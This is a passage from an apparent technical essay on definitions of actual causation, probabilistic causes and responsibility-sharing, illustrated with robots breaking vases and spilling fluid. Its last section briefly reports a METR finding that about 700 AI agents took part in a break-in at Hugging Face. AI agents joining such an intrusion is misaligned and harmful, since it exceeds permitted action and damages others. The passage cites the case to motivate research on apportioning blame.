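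Carolina Sartorio's version of the switch is even closer to *Two Spills*. As Günther describes it, a train is heading for a person tied to the track. Flipper switches it to the left. The right-hand track was broken, but Reconnecter repairs it in time, so the train would have killed the person by either route. The person dies if Flipper switches the train or Reconnecter repairs the track, which is the same equation as for the spills. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, each act is a cause. Sartorio holds that neither act was a cause, and that the person died because at least one of them occurred.

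The bodyguard example has this structure too. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Few people would credit the antidote, but the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the fish die if the first robot spills its fluid or the second one does. The antidote is a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, because we may imagine that the assassin used the poison. It is also a cause under the NESS test and its counterfactual version, because it was sufficient for survival. Under the modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause, along with the assassin's restraint.

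The table compares the definitions. The second column shows whether each definition counts A's inaction as a cause when A stays in its dock and B breaks the vase. The verdicts on the switch assume a variable for each track.

| Definition | A breaks the vase first | A stays idle | Each spill | Flipping the switch | The antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
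| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Part |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In every row, each spill gets the same verdict as the antidote. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must give this result, because the two cases have the same equation. Anyone who thinks the spills killed the fish but the antidote did not save the victim needs further information to distinguish the two cases.

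### Ruling out abnormal possibilities

Halpern proposed in 2008 that the missing information is what normally happens. He drew on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event going differently, they change something exceptional rather than something routine. If a woman leaves work at her usual time and unusually bad traffic makes her ten minutes late getting home, people blame the traffic, although she would also have been on time if she had left ten minutes earlier.

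A later form of the proposal adds a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine poisoned coffee without an antidote. Halpern thinks this is not at least as normal as what happened, so the antidote is no longer even part of a cause. To show that the spills mattered, we have to imagine that neither robot spilled anything, which is normal, so the verdict on the spills does not change.

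The ranking also helps with the switch, since it is abnormal for a train to avoid the left-hand track when the switch points that way. But it does not fix every version of the definition. Suppose the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, and both are, so the train does not arrive. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the flip is a cause of this, because if the left-hand track had been clear, the train would have been stopped on the right but not on the left. The ranking does not exclude this witness, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition excludes it because the left-hand track was not actually clear.

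Taking normality into account can also make correct verdicts wrong. The modified definition counts robot A as a cause of the vase breaking only if it can use a situation in which A stays in its dock and B sets out but fails to hit the vase, although nothing is in its way. That would be abnormal for a robot on a fixed path. If we exclude this situation, A is no longer a cause by itself, and both robots together become the cause. Halpern considers the same problem with Suzy and Billy and replies that the situation may not be so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour find this reply ad hoc because the story depends on Billy being accurate.

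Rosenberg and Glymour trace several attempts to improve the rule. Under the simple version, a gardener who regularly waters her plants does not cause them to survive, because it would be less normal for her to neglect them. Halpern therefore suggests comparing candidate causes and choosing the one with the most normal witness. He later suggests counting how many interventions a witness requires. Rosenberg and Glymour argue that each new version gets wrong some cases that earlier versions got right, and that all of them fail on the story of Suzy and Billy.

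A deeper objection is that "normal" can mean common or proper. Halpern allows moral and legal norms to affect the ranking. Suppose two robots discharge fluid into a pond, and only the combination kills the fish. One has a permit and discharges every day, and the other has no permit. It would be normal for the robot without a permit to hold back, so its spill is a cause. The other robot's spill is not a cause, even though the fish would have lived without it, because skipping its usual discharge would be less normal than what happened.

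People do talk this way when they explain accidents, and a definition meant to match ordinary explanations may have to allow for it. It is more awkward for an impact measure, because the designer wanted to find out what the agent changed before deciding which changes were acceptable, and here a rule about acceptable behaviour has already affected the answer. Fenton-Glynn notes that Halpern himself, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer later doubted whether the original definition needed this repair. They questioned whether the alleged counterexamples are genuine.

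### Verdicts that depend on the choice of variables

Halpern instead describes the cases in more detail. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), he argues that each problematic example fits two stories, about which people have different intuitions. Adding variables to the model can distinguish the stories, and the definition then agrees with intuition in each.

Halpern discusses an example by Brad Weslake in which a lamp has three switches, each with three positions, and lights up if at least two switches are in the same position. When two switches are in the same position and the third is not, the third seems irrelevant. But we could also describe the lamp as one that lights up if some position is unused. With three switches and three positions, the two descriptions are equivalent, yet under the second the third switch seems to matter. A variable for the mechanism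 inside the lamp would show which description is correct.

*Second Robot* needs extra detail for the same reason. If the only variables are $A$, $B$ and $V$, then $V = \max(A, B)$, the same equation as for the spills. Both robots would then be causes under the original definition, and the pair would be a cause under the modified one. The variables $H_A$ and $H_B$ add the fact that A hit the vase and B did not. A camera could confirm this fact, which is a good reason to prefer the model that includes it.

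Other variables are harder to justify. In *Two Spills*, let $O_2$ be 1 if only the second robot spills its fluid:

$$O_2 = S_2 \times (1 - S_1), \qquad F = \max(S_1, O_2).$$

This model gives the same result for the fish as before for every combination of spills. But since both robots spilled their fluid, $O_2$ is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and change $S_1$ to 0, the fish live, so the first spill is now a full cause under the modified definition, and the second is not even part of a cause. Without changing anything about the pond, we could define a variable for the first robot in the same way and get the opposite result, or include both variables and make each spill a cause.

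Halpern describes this effect in his forest fire example and considers it desirable. He argues that someone who includes only $O_2$ must be interested only in whether the first robot was responsible. This may be reasonable when a person asks about one suspect, but it is a poor way to compare two.

The verdicts of counterfactual NESS also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose the railway model has a variable for the right-hand track but not for the left, so that leaving the switch alone leads directly to the train's arrival. Flipping the switch is then not a cause of the arrival, because the direct path has no variable that the actual path lacks. But leaving the switch alone is a cause, because flipping it would have added the variable for the right-hand track. The two tracks are equally good, so the verdicts differ only because the modeller included a variable for one of them.

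*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes from this dependence on the model that judgements of actual causation are subjective. Halpern replies that people should argue about the model. That works well when they can check what a variable represents, but less well when two models describe every physical event the same way and differ only in how they group those events, as the pond models do. A designer who uses one of these definitions would at least have to choose the variables before an accident and treat robots with similar roles in the same way.

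### Dyrkolbotn's demand for evidence

In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) proposes a principle for deciding when one process has preempted another. He begins with unequal overdetermination. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full dose, and Bob dies. Julie's dose was enough by itself, so Jane's is not a necessary element of any sufficient set, and her act is not a cause under the NESS test. It is not a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition either. Bob would have lived if Julie had given him nothing, so Julie's act is a cause by itself, and AC3 rules out any larger cause that includes both acts.

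Now suppose Julie could only have chosen between a half dose and a full one. Changing her act alone no longer saves Bob, because two half doses would have killed him. We have to change both acts, so Jane becomes part of a cause. The NESS test also gives a different result, because Jane's half dose is now sufficient whatever Julie chooses. Yet Jane and Julie each did the same thing in both versions. It is hard to see why Jane's role should depend on an option Julie did not take.

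Adding more people also changes the result under the modified definition. If Mary and Mia each give 99% of a lethal dose in place of Julie, Jane is part of a cause again, even though her half dose is now a smaller share of the total.

Dyrkolbotn's *principle of presumption* is that we should treat a possible cause as a cause unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it. His formal version applies to any theory of causation and has three steps:

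1. A *putative cause* is one that we could turn into a but-for cause by changing some of the things the theory counts as causes, while holding some of the other variables at their actual values.
2. A *preempted cause* is a putative cause that the theory does not count as a cause.
3. Whenever such a change turns a preempted cause into a but-for cause, at least one variable that the theory does not count as a cause must also differ from its actual value.

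Robot B meets this condition. B becomes a but-for cause only if we stop A from hitting the vase, and then $H_B$ changes from 0 to 1. The evidence that A preempted B is that B never hit the vase. Jane's case contains no such evidence, because her poison was in Bob's body and no variable shows that Julie's dose stopped it from working. Dyrkolbotn argues that if there was such a mechanism, the modeller should include it.

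The principle gives a better reason to excuse B than AC3 does. Dyrkolbotn points out that applying the modified definition requires imagining that B fails to hit an unbroken vase, which is impossible under the model's equations. The principle requires only that B did not hit the vase. Its drawback is that even very small contributions count as causes. If Jane had given Bob 1% of a lethal dose, she would still be a cause of his death, and a robot that let one drop fall into the poisoned pond would be a cause of the fish dying. Dyrkolbotn accepts this because he takes "cause" to mean anything that contributed, but it makes measuring the size of a contribution more important.

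The principle also depends on the choice of variables. In the pond model with $O_2$, the second robot's spill does not count as a cause under the modified definition. If the first robot had not spilled its fluid, the second spill would be a but-for cause, and $O_2$ would change from 0 to 1. This change formally counts as evidence that something blocked the second spill. But $O_2$ only records which robots spilled their fluid, so we cannot infer from it whether the second robot's fluid reached the fish. The principle works only if the evidence comes from something an investigator could observe separately, such as a collision.

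Dyrkolbotn does not offer a complete definition, and he knew of no widely accepted theory in this framework that satisfied his principle.

### Definitions fitted to intuitions

Researchers have judged most of these definitions by whether they match intuitions about a small set of stories. Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues, whom Dyrkolbotn quotes, criticised this as "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples". The history of the Halpern–Pearl definition supports their criticism, since one example led to the 2005 update, others to the modified version, and still others to the rules about normality. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that it is useful.

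One response is to begin with general principles, as Dyrkolbotn does. But principles need support too, and people disagree about them. Beckers and Vennekens proposed that if an act is a cause of an outcome, then not doing it would not also have been a cause. Dyrkolbotn rejects this. Suppose Bob has already had half a lethal dose each of poisons A and B, and someone chooses which of the two to give him next. Giving him A seems to be a cause of his death, but so would giving him B instead.

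In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) tries to derive a definition from the purpose of causal claims, which he argues is to help people communicate and learn the structure of a causal model. Someone unsure whether a model is complete should also consider simpler versions with some of its arrows missing. Under his definition, an act is an actual cause if, in at least one suitable simplification, the outcome might have been different without it.

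For *Second Robot*, we remove the arrow from $H_B$ to $V$. The vase then breaks if A hits it, and may or may not break otherwise. In this simpler model the vase might have survived if A had stayed in its dock, so A is a cause. No suitable simplification makes B a cause. In *Two Spills* we can remove the arrow from either robot, so each spill is a cause.

This gives the definition a purpose that does not depend on intuitions about Suzy and Billy. But Beckers still thinks it must give defensible verdicts on the usual examples, and he reports that it agrees with his 2021 definition on all the examples he discussed then. He also mentions a case where it does better than the 2021 definition, which could count Suzy's failure to throw as a cause of the bottle breaking if the model had a variable for whether her aim was accurate.

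A robot designer has a different purpose, to prevent the next accident. Rosenberg and Glymour point out that when a machine's design is known, there is a fact about which repairs would restore the right output. By this standard the modified definition does well on *Two Spills*, because the designer has to change both robots to save the fish, and under the definition the cause is the pair. It does less well on *Second Robot*, where only A counts as a cause. If the designer reprograms A to go around the vase but leaves B unchanged, B will break the vase a second later.

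## Actual causes when the mechanisms themselves are chancy

Most of these definitions assume that the equations determine the outcome once the noise values are fixed. Often nobody knows those values, and some outcomes may be random even given complete information. We then cannot say that the vase would have survived without the act, only that it would have been more likely to survive. The natural replacement for the but-for test is to require that a cause make its effect more likely.

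### Causes that lower the chance of their effects

Let $P(\varphi \mid do(X=x))$ be the probability of an outcome $\varphi$ after an intervention sets $X$ to $x$. An act $X=x$ *raises the probability* of $\varphi$, compared with an alternative $x'$, if

$$P(\varphi \mid do(X=x)) > P(\varphi \mid do(X=x')).$$

We compare the probability of the effect when we make the candidate cause happen with its probability when we prevent it. Observing the candidate cause is not enough. A storm is more likely when a barometer needle points to "storm", but pushing the needle there does not make a storm more likely. If the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, this comparison reduces to the but-for test.

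Fenton-Glynn shows that raising the probability of an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing it. He returns to Corleone and Barzini, who both want the police chief dead, but makes their gunmen unreliable. If Corleone gives his order, his gunman Sonny shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.5. If Sonny misses, the bodyguards still rush the chief to safety. If Sonny does not shoot, Barzini's gunman Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. Both bosses give their orders, and Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

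With both orders given, the chance of death was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.45 + 0.081 = 0.531.$$

Without Corleone's order, no one would have preempted Turk, and the chance of death would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Corleone's order lowered that chance to 0.531, because it meant that a worse marksman would probably shoot instead of Turk, but it still caused the death. Without Barzini's order, the chance would have been 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so his order raised it to 0.531. It did not cause the death, though, because Turk never fired.

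Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation* gives a version of the gunmen example that relies on radioactive decay, so hidden facts about aim can't explain the result. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter. One person puts a lump of uranium-232 next to the counter, enough atoms happen to decay, and the bomb explodes. A bystander had decided to put down a far more active lump of thorium-228 if the first person did not act. Placing the uranium caused the explosion even though it made an explosion less likely.

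The collisions in *Second Robot* can be chancy too. Suppose A's collision breaks the vase with probability 0.5. If the vase survives, B hits it a moment later and breaks it with probability 0.8. In this case, A breaks it. With both robots on the path, the chance of breakage was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. It would have been 0.8 without A and 0.5 without B. Both robots raised the chance, but B raised it four times as much as A, even though B never touched an intact vase.

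### Raising the probability along a complete process

The original Halpern–Pearl definition cannot handle these cases as it stands, because it requires the outcome to occur for certain when the cause is present and some other variables are held fixed. If we hold fixed that Turk does not shoot, Corleone's order gives only a 0.45 chance of death.

Fenton-Glynn keeps the structure of the definition and replaces certainty with a comparison of probabilities. Suppose $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both occurred. Then $X=x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if we can find an alternative $x'$, and divide the other variables into a group $W$ with chosen values $w$ and a group $Z$, so that

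$$P(\varphi \mid do(x, w, z^*)) > P(\varphi \mid do(x', w))$$

for every choice of variables from $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for their actual values. The choice may be empty, and then the condition just requires $x$ to raise the probability while we hold $W$ fixed. The other choices test whether the process from cause to effect ran all the way through. If some step on the way did not happen, putting that step at its actual value removes the advantage of $x$ over $x'$. A last condition, as in the original, removes irrelevant parts of $X$.

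To test Corleone's order, we hold fixed that Barzini gave his order and Turk did not shoot. The chance of death is then 0.45 with Corleone's order and about 0 without it. Adding the fact that Sonny shot raises the chance with the order to 0.5. Both 0.45 and 0.5 are higher than the chance without the order, so Corleone's order is a cause. To test Barzini's order, we hold fixed that Sonny did not shoot. Barzini's order then raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.81, but adding the fact that Turk did not shoot brings it back to about 0, so his order is not a cause.

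The same reasoning applies to the robots. Let $K_A$ be 1 if A's collision breaks the vase and 0 otherwise, and define $K_B$ in the same way for B. If we hold $K_B$ at 0, A's setting out raises the chance of breakage from 0 to 0.5, and to 1 once we add that A's collision broke the vase. B's setting out can affect the vase only through $K_B$, which was 0, so B is not a cause.

*Door* has no intermediate steps to check. Opening the door raises the chance of breakage from 0.4 to 0.5, so if the robot opens it and the vase breaks, opening it is a cause. If the robot shuts the door and the vase breaks, shutting it is not a cause, because it lowers the chance. In Fenton-Glynn's terms, the vase breaks despite the shut door.

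So under this definition, opening the door causes every breakage that follows. If the robot opens the door a thousand times, about 500 vases break, and all 500 count as caused by the robot, even though about 400 would have broken with the door shut.

More detail can change this. Suppose passing lorries shake the shelf and break the vase on 40% of days, whether or not the door is open. An open door also lets in a draught strong enough to break the vase on one day in six, independently of the lorries. The chance of breakage with the door open is again 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Of the 500 broken vases, lorries alone break about 333, the draught alone breaks about 100, and either would have been enough to break the remaining 67 or so. If we add a variable for the draught, opening the door stops being a cause in the 333 cases, because no strong draught came. It is a cause of the other 167 or so breakages.

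Fenton-Glynn's rule for choosing between two such models is to accept a verdict that one event caused another only if no richer suitable model would overturn it. A suitable model must give the true chances after any intervention, and its variables must stand for reasonably natural states of affairs that do not overlap in meaning. It must also leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously, a requirement he concedes is vague. The draught is a natural thing to include, so the rule favours the model that includes it. But the rule helps only if an intermediate process exists.

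Whether an act counts as a cause also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Fenton-Glynn imagines a patient whose chance of recovery is 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. A doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not. He therefore prefers to define causes relative to a stated alternative. A designer who always uses inaction as the alternative would credit this doctor with the recovery and miss that the second dose made it less likely.

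### Processes that fizzle out

Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb published a similar account in 2011, which Fenton-Glynn compares with his own. Like him, they hold some variables fixed and ask whether the act changes the probability of the outcome. The two accounts differ mainly in how they test whether the process is complete. Where Fenton-Glynn sets the intermediate steps to their actual values, Twardy and Korb give each step the probability distribution it would have had after the act alone, and require the probability of the outcome to stay the same. They also require that, given the act, changing the fixed variables from their actual values does not change that probability.

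Both accounts give the right answer when Sonny kills the chief. They differ when a chancy process *fizzles*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's term for stopping without being interrupted.

Suppose both bosses give their orders, but by chance neither Sonny nor Turk shoots, and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Neither order caused the death. To test Corleone's order under Twardy and Korb's account, we hold Barzini's order and Turk's failure to shoot at their actual values. Corleone's order then changes the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45. Resetting Sonny's chance of shooting to 0.9 makes no difference, because it was already 0.9. The order therefore passes the test, although Corleone's gunman never fired. It fails under Fenton-Glynn's definition, because once we add that Sonny did not shoot, the order no longer raises the chance of death.

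Twardy and Korb's test can also wrongly reject a real cause. Suppose Sonny does not shoot, but Turk does, and kills the chief. Barzini's order is now plainly a cause. If we hold fixed that Sonny did not shoot, the order gives a 0.81 chance of death. The test then resets Turk's chance of shooting to what it was before anyone knew what Sonny would do, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance of death falls to 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081. Since this differs from 0.81, the order fails the test.

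Twardy and Korb were defining "causal relevance", a broader notion that includes acts that make an outcome less likely. Shutting the door is causally relevant to a breakage because it changes the chance of one. Fenton-Glynn argues that his examples still count against them, because causal relevance also requires a complete process. Twardy and Korb accept that a full theory would need a separate account of what causal processes are.

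Fizzling is common in robotics. For example, a robot can brush against a vase without breaking it, and an hour later a cat can knock the vase off the shelf. A definition that uses only the chances at each step cannot distinguish this from a case where the robot broke the vase.

### Probability-raising causes in a Markov decision process

Christel Baier and colleagues apply probability raising directly to MDPs. They treat a set of states $C$ as a possible cause of reaching a set of bad states $E$, and compare probabilities under every policy $\pi$ that might reach $C$. The set is a *global* probability-raising cause if, for every such policy,

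$$P_\pi(\text{reach } E \mid \text{reach } C) > P_\pi(\text{reach } E).$$

The set $C$ is a *strict* cause of $E$ if, for each state in $C$, reaching that state before any other state in $C$ raises the probability of $E$.

For example, suppose chance alone decides which door of a house opens. The front door opens on 40% of days, and the vase then breaks with probability 0.5. The back door opens on 10% of days, and no door opens on the other 50%. In both of these cases, the vase breaks with probability 0.4. The overall chance of breakage is 0.44. Given that some door opened, the chance is 0.24/0.5 = 0.48, so the two open-door states together are a global cause. They are not a strict cause, because the chance with the back door open is only 0.4.

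The strict condition is easier to check. Baier and colleagues' algorithm for it runs in polynomial time. Their original method for the global condition uses polynomial memory, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP. The global condition is harder to check because policies can reach the states in $C$ in many different proportions, and the condition must hold for all of them.

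Under these definitions, an agent's act is not a cause if the agent's policy makes that act certain. If the robot in *Door* can choose whether to open the door and its policy is to open it every time, the chance of breakage given an open door is 0.5. The overall chance is also 0.5, so the open door is not a cause. If the door instead opens by chance on half of all days, the overall chance is 0.45 and the open door is a cause. The comparison works for events that a policy cannot bring about with certainty, such as a sensor failing. It does not measure the difference between one policy and another, which is what a baseline measures.

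Probability-raising also fails to identify actual causes. In the chancy *Second Robot*, suppose A always sets out and B sets out on half of the days, chosen at random. The vase breaks with probability 0.9 when B sets out and 0.7 overall, so B's setting out is a probability-raising cause. It still counts as one on a day when A broke the vase before B arrived, even though B's setting out did not cause the break that day.

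### Possible outcomes without probabilities

Sometimes a designer knows what might happen but not how likely it is. Shakil Khan and colleagues study this case in the situation calculus, a logic that describes the state of the world by the sequence of actions that led to it. In its nondeterministic version, the environment responds to each of the agent's actions in one of several ways, and the agent does not control which. An action *certainly causes* an effect if it is a cause under every possible sequence of responses, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause under at least one.

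In *Door*, opening the door possibly but not certainly causes the vase to break, because the vase may survive. In the chancy *Second Robot*, before anyone knows how the collisions turn out, both robots possibly cause the breakage and neither certainly does. Once the responses are known, A is the cause. The two labels help describe what an incomplete record supports, but "possibly" covers everything from a one-in-a-million accident to a near certainty.

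Beckers also leaves out probabilities. In his nondeterministic models, an equation can give a set of possible values instead of a single value. He works out what might have happened otherwise by changing the act and following the equations. A variable keeps its actual value if its direct causes keep theirs. If its direct causes change, it may take any value that its equation allows. The outcome depends on the act if it *might* have been different under some alternative. Actual causation is this kind of dependence, either in the model or in one of the suitable simplifications described earlier.

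This handles the chancy *Second Robot* without any simplification. If A had stayed in its dock, B would have reached an intact vase and might have failed to break it, so A is a cause. If B had stayed in its dock, A's collision would have been the same and the vase would still have broken, so B is not a cause. Chance makes this case easier than the deterministic one, where B was certain to break the vase and Beckers had to remove an arrow from the model.

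*Door* is more troublesome because the vase may break or survive whether the door is open or shut. If the robot opens the door and the vase breaks, the vase might have survived with the door shut, so opening the door is a cause. By the same reasoning, if the robot shuts the door and the vase breaks, shutting the door is a cause, although it lowered the risk from 0.5 to 0.4. This would hold even if it had lowered the risk from 0.99 to 0.01, so a robot that shuts doors to protect vases would be a cause of every breakage it failed to prevent.

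The modeller can avoid this in some cases. Suppose one gust decides both outcomes, as before, and the model includes its strength. A gust that breaks the vase behind a shut door would also have broken it with the door open, so shutting the door is no longer a cause. It counted as one only because the model left out the gust. If the air in the hall is turbulent and the door changes how it moves, there is no such variable to add. The verdict that shutting the door was a cause is then easier to defend, because if the outcomes with the door open and shut are independent draws, a vase that broke behind the shut door had an even chance of surviving with the door open.

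In such a model, opening or shutting the door can be a cause of what happens to the vase only if the modeller draws an arrow from the door to the vase. Without the arrow, the vase keeps its actual outcome when the door changes. The equation doesn't show that the door matters, because the possible outcomes are the same for both of its positions. Drawing the arrow means claiming that the chance event might have turned out differently if the door had been in the other position, just as a coin might have landed differently if tossed with the other hand.

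The table gives the verdicts when the vase has broken. For *Door*, the models contain only the door and the vase. Twardy and Korb's row shows causal relevance.

| Account | Opening the door | Shutting the door | Robot A, which broke the vase | Robot B, one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fenton-Glynn | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Twardy and Korb | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
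| Beckers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Averaging over witnesses

All four accounts give yes-or-no answers. The three that separate A from B do so by searching for a suitable set of variables to hold fixed or arrows to remove, and the number of sets doubles with each extra variable. In September 2026, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed *probabilistic causal impact*, which replaces the search with an average and gives each candidate a score.

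The introductory example is a bank that rarely lends to women. The bank checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. It usually follows the result of a check, but makes a few exceptions. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. Her gender seems to be the cause, since her credit played no part. But if only her gender had been different, the bank would probably have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, calculated for someone with Alice's other characteristics, is 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit, which wrongly ranks her credit above her gender.

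Halpern's remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man who had not failed one, she would have got the loan. Urbaniak and colleagues build this into an average. The user lists the *suspects*, which may be causes, and the possible witnesses. A computer then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw values for all the noise in the model.
2. Draw a set $C$ of suspects that includes the candidate $X$, and a set $T$ of witnesses.
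3. Run the model with $C$ and $T$ at their actual values, and record the outcome $Y^s$.
4. Run it again with the same noise and the same witnesses, but with different values for $C$, and record the outcome $Y^n$.
5. Score 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome $y^*$ and the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

If $\Gamma(C,T)$ is the probability of drawing each combination from all the permitted ones, the score for $X$ is

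$$\text{PCI}(X) = \sum_{(C,T):\, X \in C} \Gamma(C,T)\; P(Y^s = y^*,\; Y^n \neq y^*).$$

Without witnesses, Alice's credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If the failed check serves as a witness half the time, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199, which correctly ranks gender above credit. If outcomes are continuous, the user can replace the last step with a measure of how far each run's outcome is from the actual one.

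Averaging can also give less weight to unlikely circumstances. Urbaniak and colleagues compare two people who each drop a lit match and start a fire at a petrol station. One is standing next to a pump. The other is two hundred feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. Both matches count as causes of the fire because each case has a witness. Giving unlikely witnesses little weight can give the second person a lower score than the first.

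In *Door*, with the robot's choice as the only suspect and no witnesses, the score equals the probability of necessity and sufficiency, so opening the door scores between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the mechanism. Shutting the door before a breakage scores 0 if one gust determines both outcomes, 0.2 if the outcomes are independent draws, and 0.4 with the east and west winds. These scores are more informative than answering "yes" for both acts, but the user has to know the mechanism.

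For the chancy *Second Robot*, suppose we test one robot at a time and, in half the draws, hold fixed the witness that B did not break the vase. Robot A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.10. Without the witness they would score 0.05 and 0.20, so holding it fixed puts them in the right order. B's score is not zero because the average covers every way the chance events could have gone, including those where A fails and B breaks the vase. Urbaniak and colleagues think a preempted cause should keep such a small share, below that of the cause that produced the outcome.

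But the scores can still rank the robots in the wrong order. Suppose A's collision breaks the vase with probability only 0.2, and B's with probability 0.9, and A again happens to break the vase. With the same settings, A scores 0.055 and B scores 0.18, so B gets most of the credit even though it did nothing. To reverse this order, the user would have to hold the witness fixed in more than 78% of draws. It is better to average only over noise that is consistent with what happened. B's score then falls to zero, because A's collision did break the vase.

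The scores also depend on which suspect sets the computer can draw. In *Two Spills*, changing one spill at a time never saves the fish, so both robots score zero unless the computer also draws the pair. If it draws each robot alone and the pair equally often, each robot scores one third. But drawing pairs can also give an irrelevant event a positive score when it is paired with a real cause. Suppose the robot in *Door* also beeps, and one gust decides both outcomes. If the computer draws the door alone, the beep alone and the pair equally often, the door scores 0.067 and the beep scores 0.033, because changing the beep together with the door sometimes saves the vase. Halpern's minimality condition would exclude the beep.

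### Agreement with Halpern, and tests at scale

Urbaniak and colleagues proved that replacing a search with an average need not lose actual causes. They consider one fixed value of the noise and Halpern's modified definition. Whenever a set of events is an actual cause, its contribution to the average is greater than zero, provided that three conditions hold:

- every permitted combination of suspects and witnesses has some chance of being drawn;
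- every alternative value does too;
- no suspect is a fixed function of the others.

Under further conditions, the agreement holds in both directions, except when the user looks only for the highest contribution. That search can miss a cause made up of several events when a smaller set is also a cause.

The theorem covers only whether a contribution is zero when the noise is fixed. It doesn't guarantee that the actual cause will have the highest score once the noise varies, so B could score higher than A.

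They also ran ten checks on an artificial model with known answers. The model included causes that were both necessary and sufficient, overdetermined causes, preempted causes and an irrelevant variable. The scores passed all ten checks. The active cause scored above the preempted one, and the irrelevant variable scored no more than sampling noise could explain. A pass meant only that a gap exceeded sampling noise, so the gap could still be small.

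On a family of larger problems, with a one-hour limit for each size, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and was still correct more than 85% of the time at about 60 variables. These runs used only the necessity half of the score, since Halpern's definition has no separate test of sufficiency. In the worst case, only one rare combination of witnesses reveals a cause, and finding it by sampling can take as long as checking every combination.

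The method also works where a but-for test gives no useful answer. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask rule, the but-for test could not distinguish between the two policies as causes of the infection peak passing a threshold. The method scored the lockdown about twice as high as the mask rule, and higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. Urbaniak and colleagues also applied the method to a house-valuation system trained on millions of records. Nobody knows the right attributions for that system, so this application shows only that the calculation is feasible.

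The biggest difficulty is that the user first needs a complete causal model, with an equation for every variable and a distribution for the noise, because both runs have to share the same chance events. As the three mechanisms in *Door* show, an MDP does not supply such a model, and a neural network flexible enough to learn any of the three would not reveal which is correct. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that fit the data, weighted by how plausible each one is. They accept that others may prefer to report the range of scores, which is the more honest choice for *Door*.

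### Whether there is a fact about the cause

Suppose a physicist bombards an unstable atom with neutrons. This makes the atom more likely to decay within the hour, and it does, though it might have decayed anyway. Fenton-Glynn, following David Lewis, thinks we can reasonably call the bombardment a cause. On this view, causing a chancy outcome takes only a raised chance and a completed process, so there is no further fact to discover about whether the bombardment caused this decay.

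Others would say that the bombardment caused some decays, that the rest would have happened anyway, and that we learn from the change in probability only how likely each explanation is. Halpern's models fit this view because they put all the chance in the noise, so each value of the noise determines whether an event was an actual cause. As Urbaniak and colleagues note, one can put a distribution over the noise and calculate the probability that an event was an actual cause. This view is clearly right when a gust in the street determines whether the vase breaks, because someone with a wind gauge could find out whether the robot caused the breakage.

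The atom has no gauge, and the bombardment is part of the random process, so the arguments over Morgenbesser's coin give little reason to expect a fact about whether the atom would have decayed without the bombardment. If there is no such fact, a probability of causation of 0.2 or 0.6 would not be the probability of anything definite.

Lewis's view avoids such facts, but it can attribute many more breakages to the robot than opening the door adds. Suppose opening the door changes the turbulence in the hall and there is no separate draught to look for. If 500 vases break in a thousand openings, the robot causes all 500 on this view, although only about 100 more break than with the doors shut. If opening the door raised the chance of a breakage from 0.499 to 0.5, the robot would still cause all 500, although only about one would be extra.

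A defender can reply that causing harm differs from adding to it, since in the original *Second Robot*, A causes a breakage without adding one. That is true, but in that case a collision connects A, but not B, to the broken vase. In the turbulent hall, no event distinguishes the breakages that came from opening the door from the others. It seems better to say that the robot raised the chance of breakage by 0.1, and that no further fact settles whether it caused this particular breakage.

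## Dividing one side effect among several agents

Even if both robots in *Two Spills* caused the fish to die, a designer must still decide how large a penalty to give each one. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 AI agents had joined a single break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Removing any one agent might have made almost no difference, although together they carried out the whole attack.

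### How far an act was from being decisive

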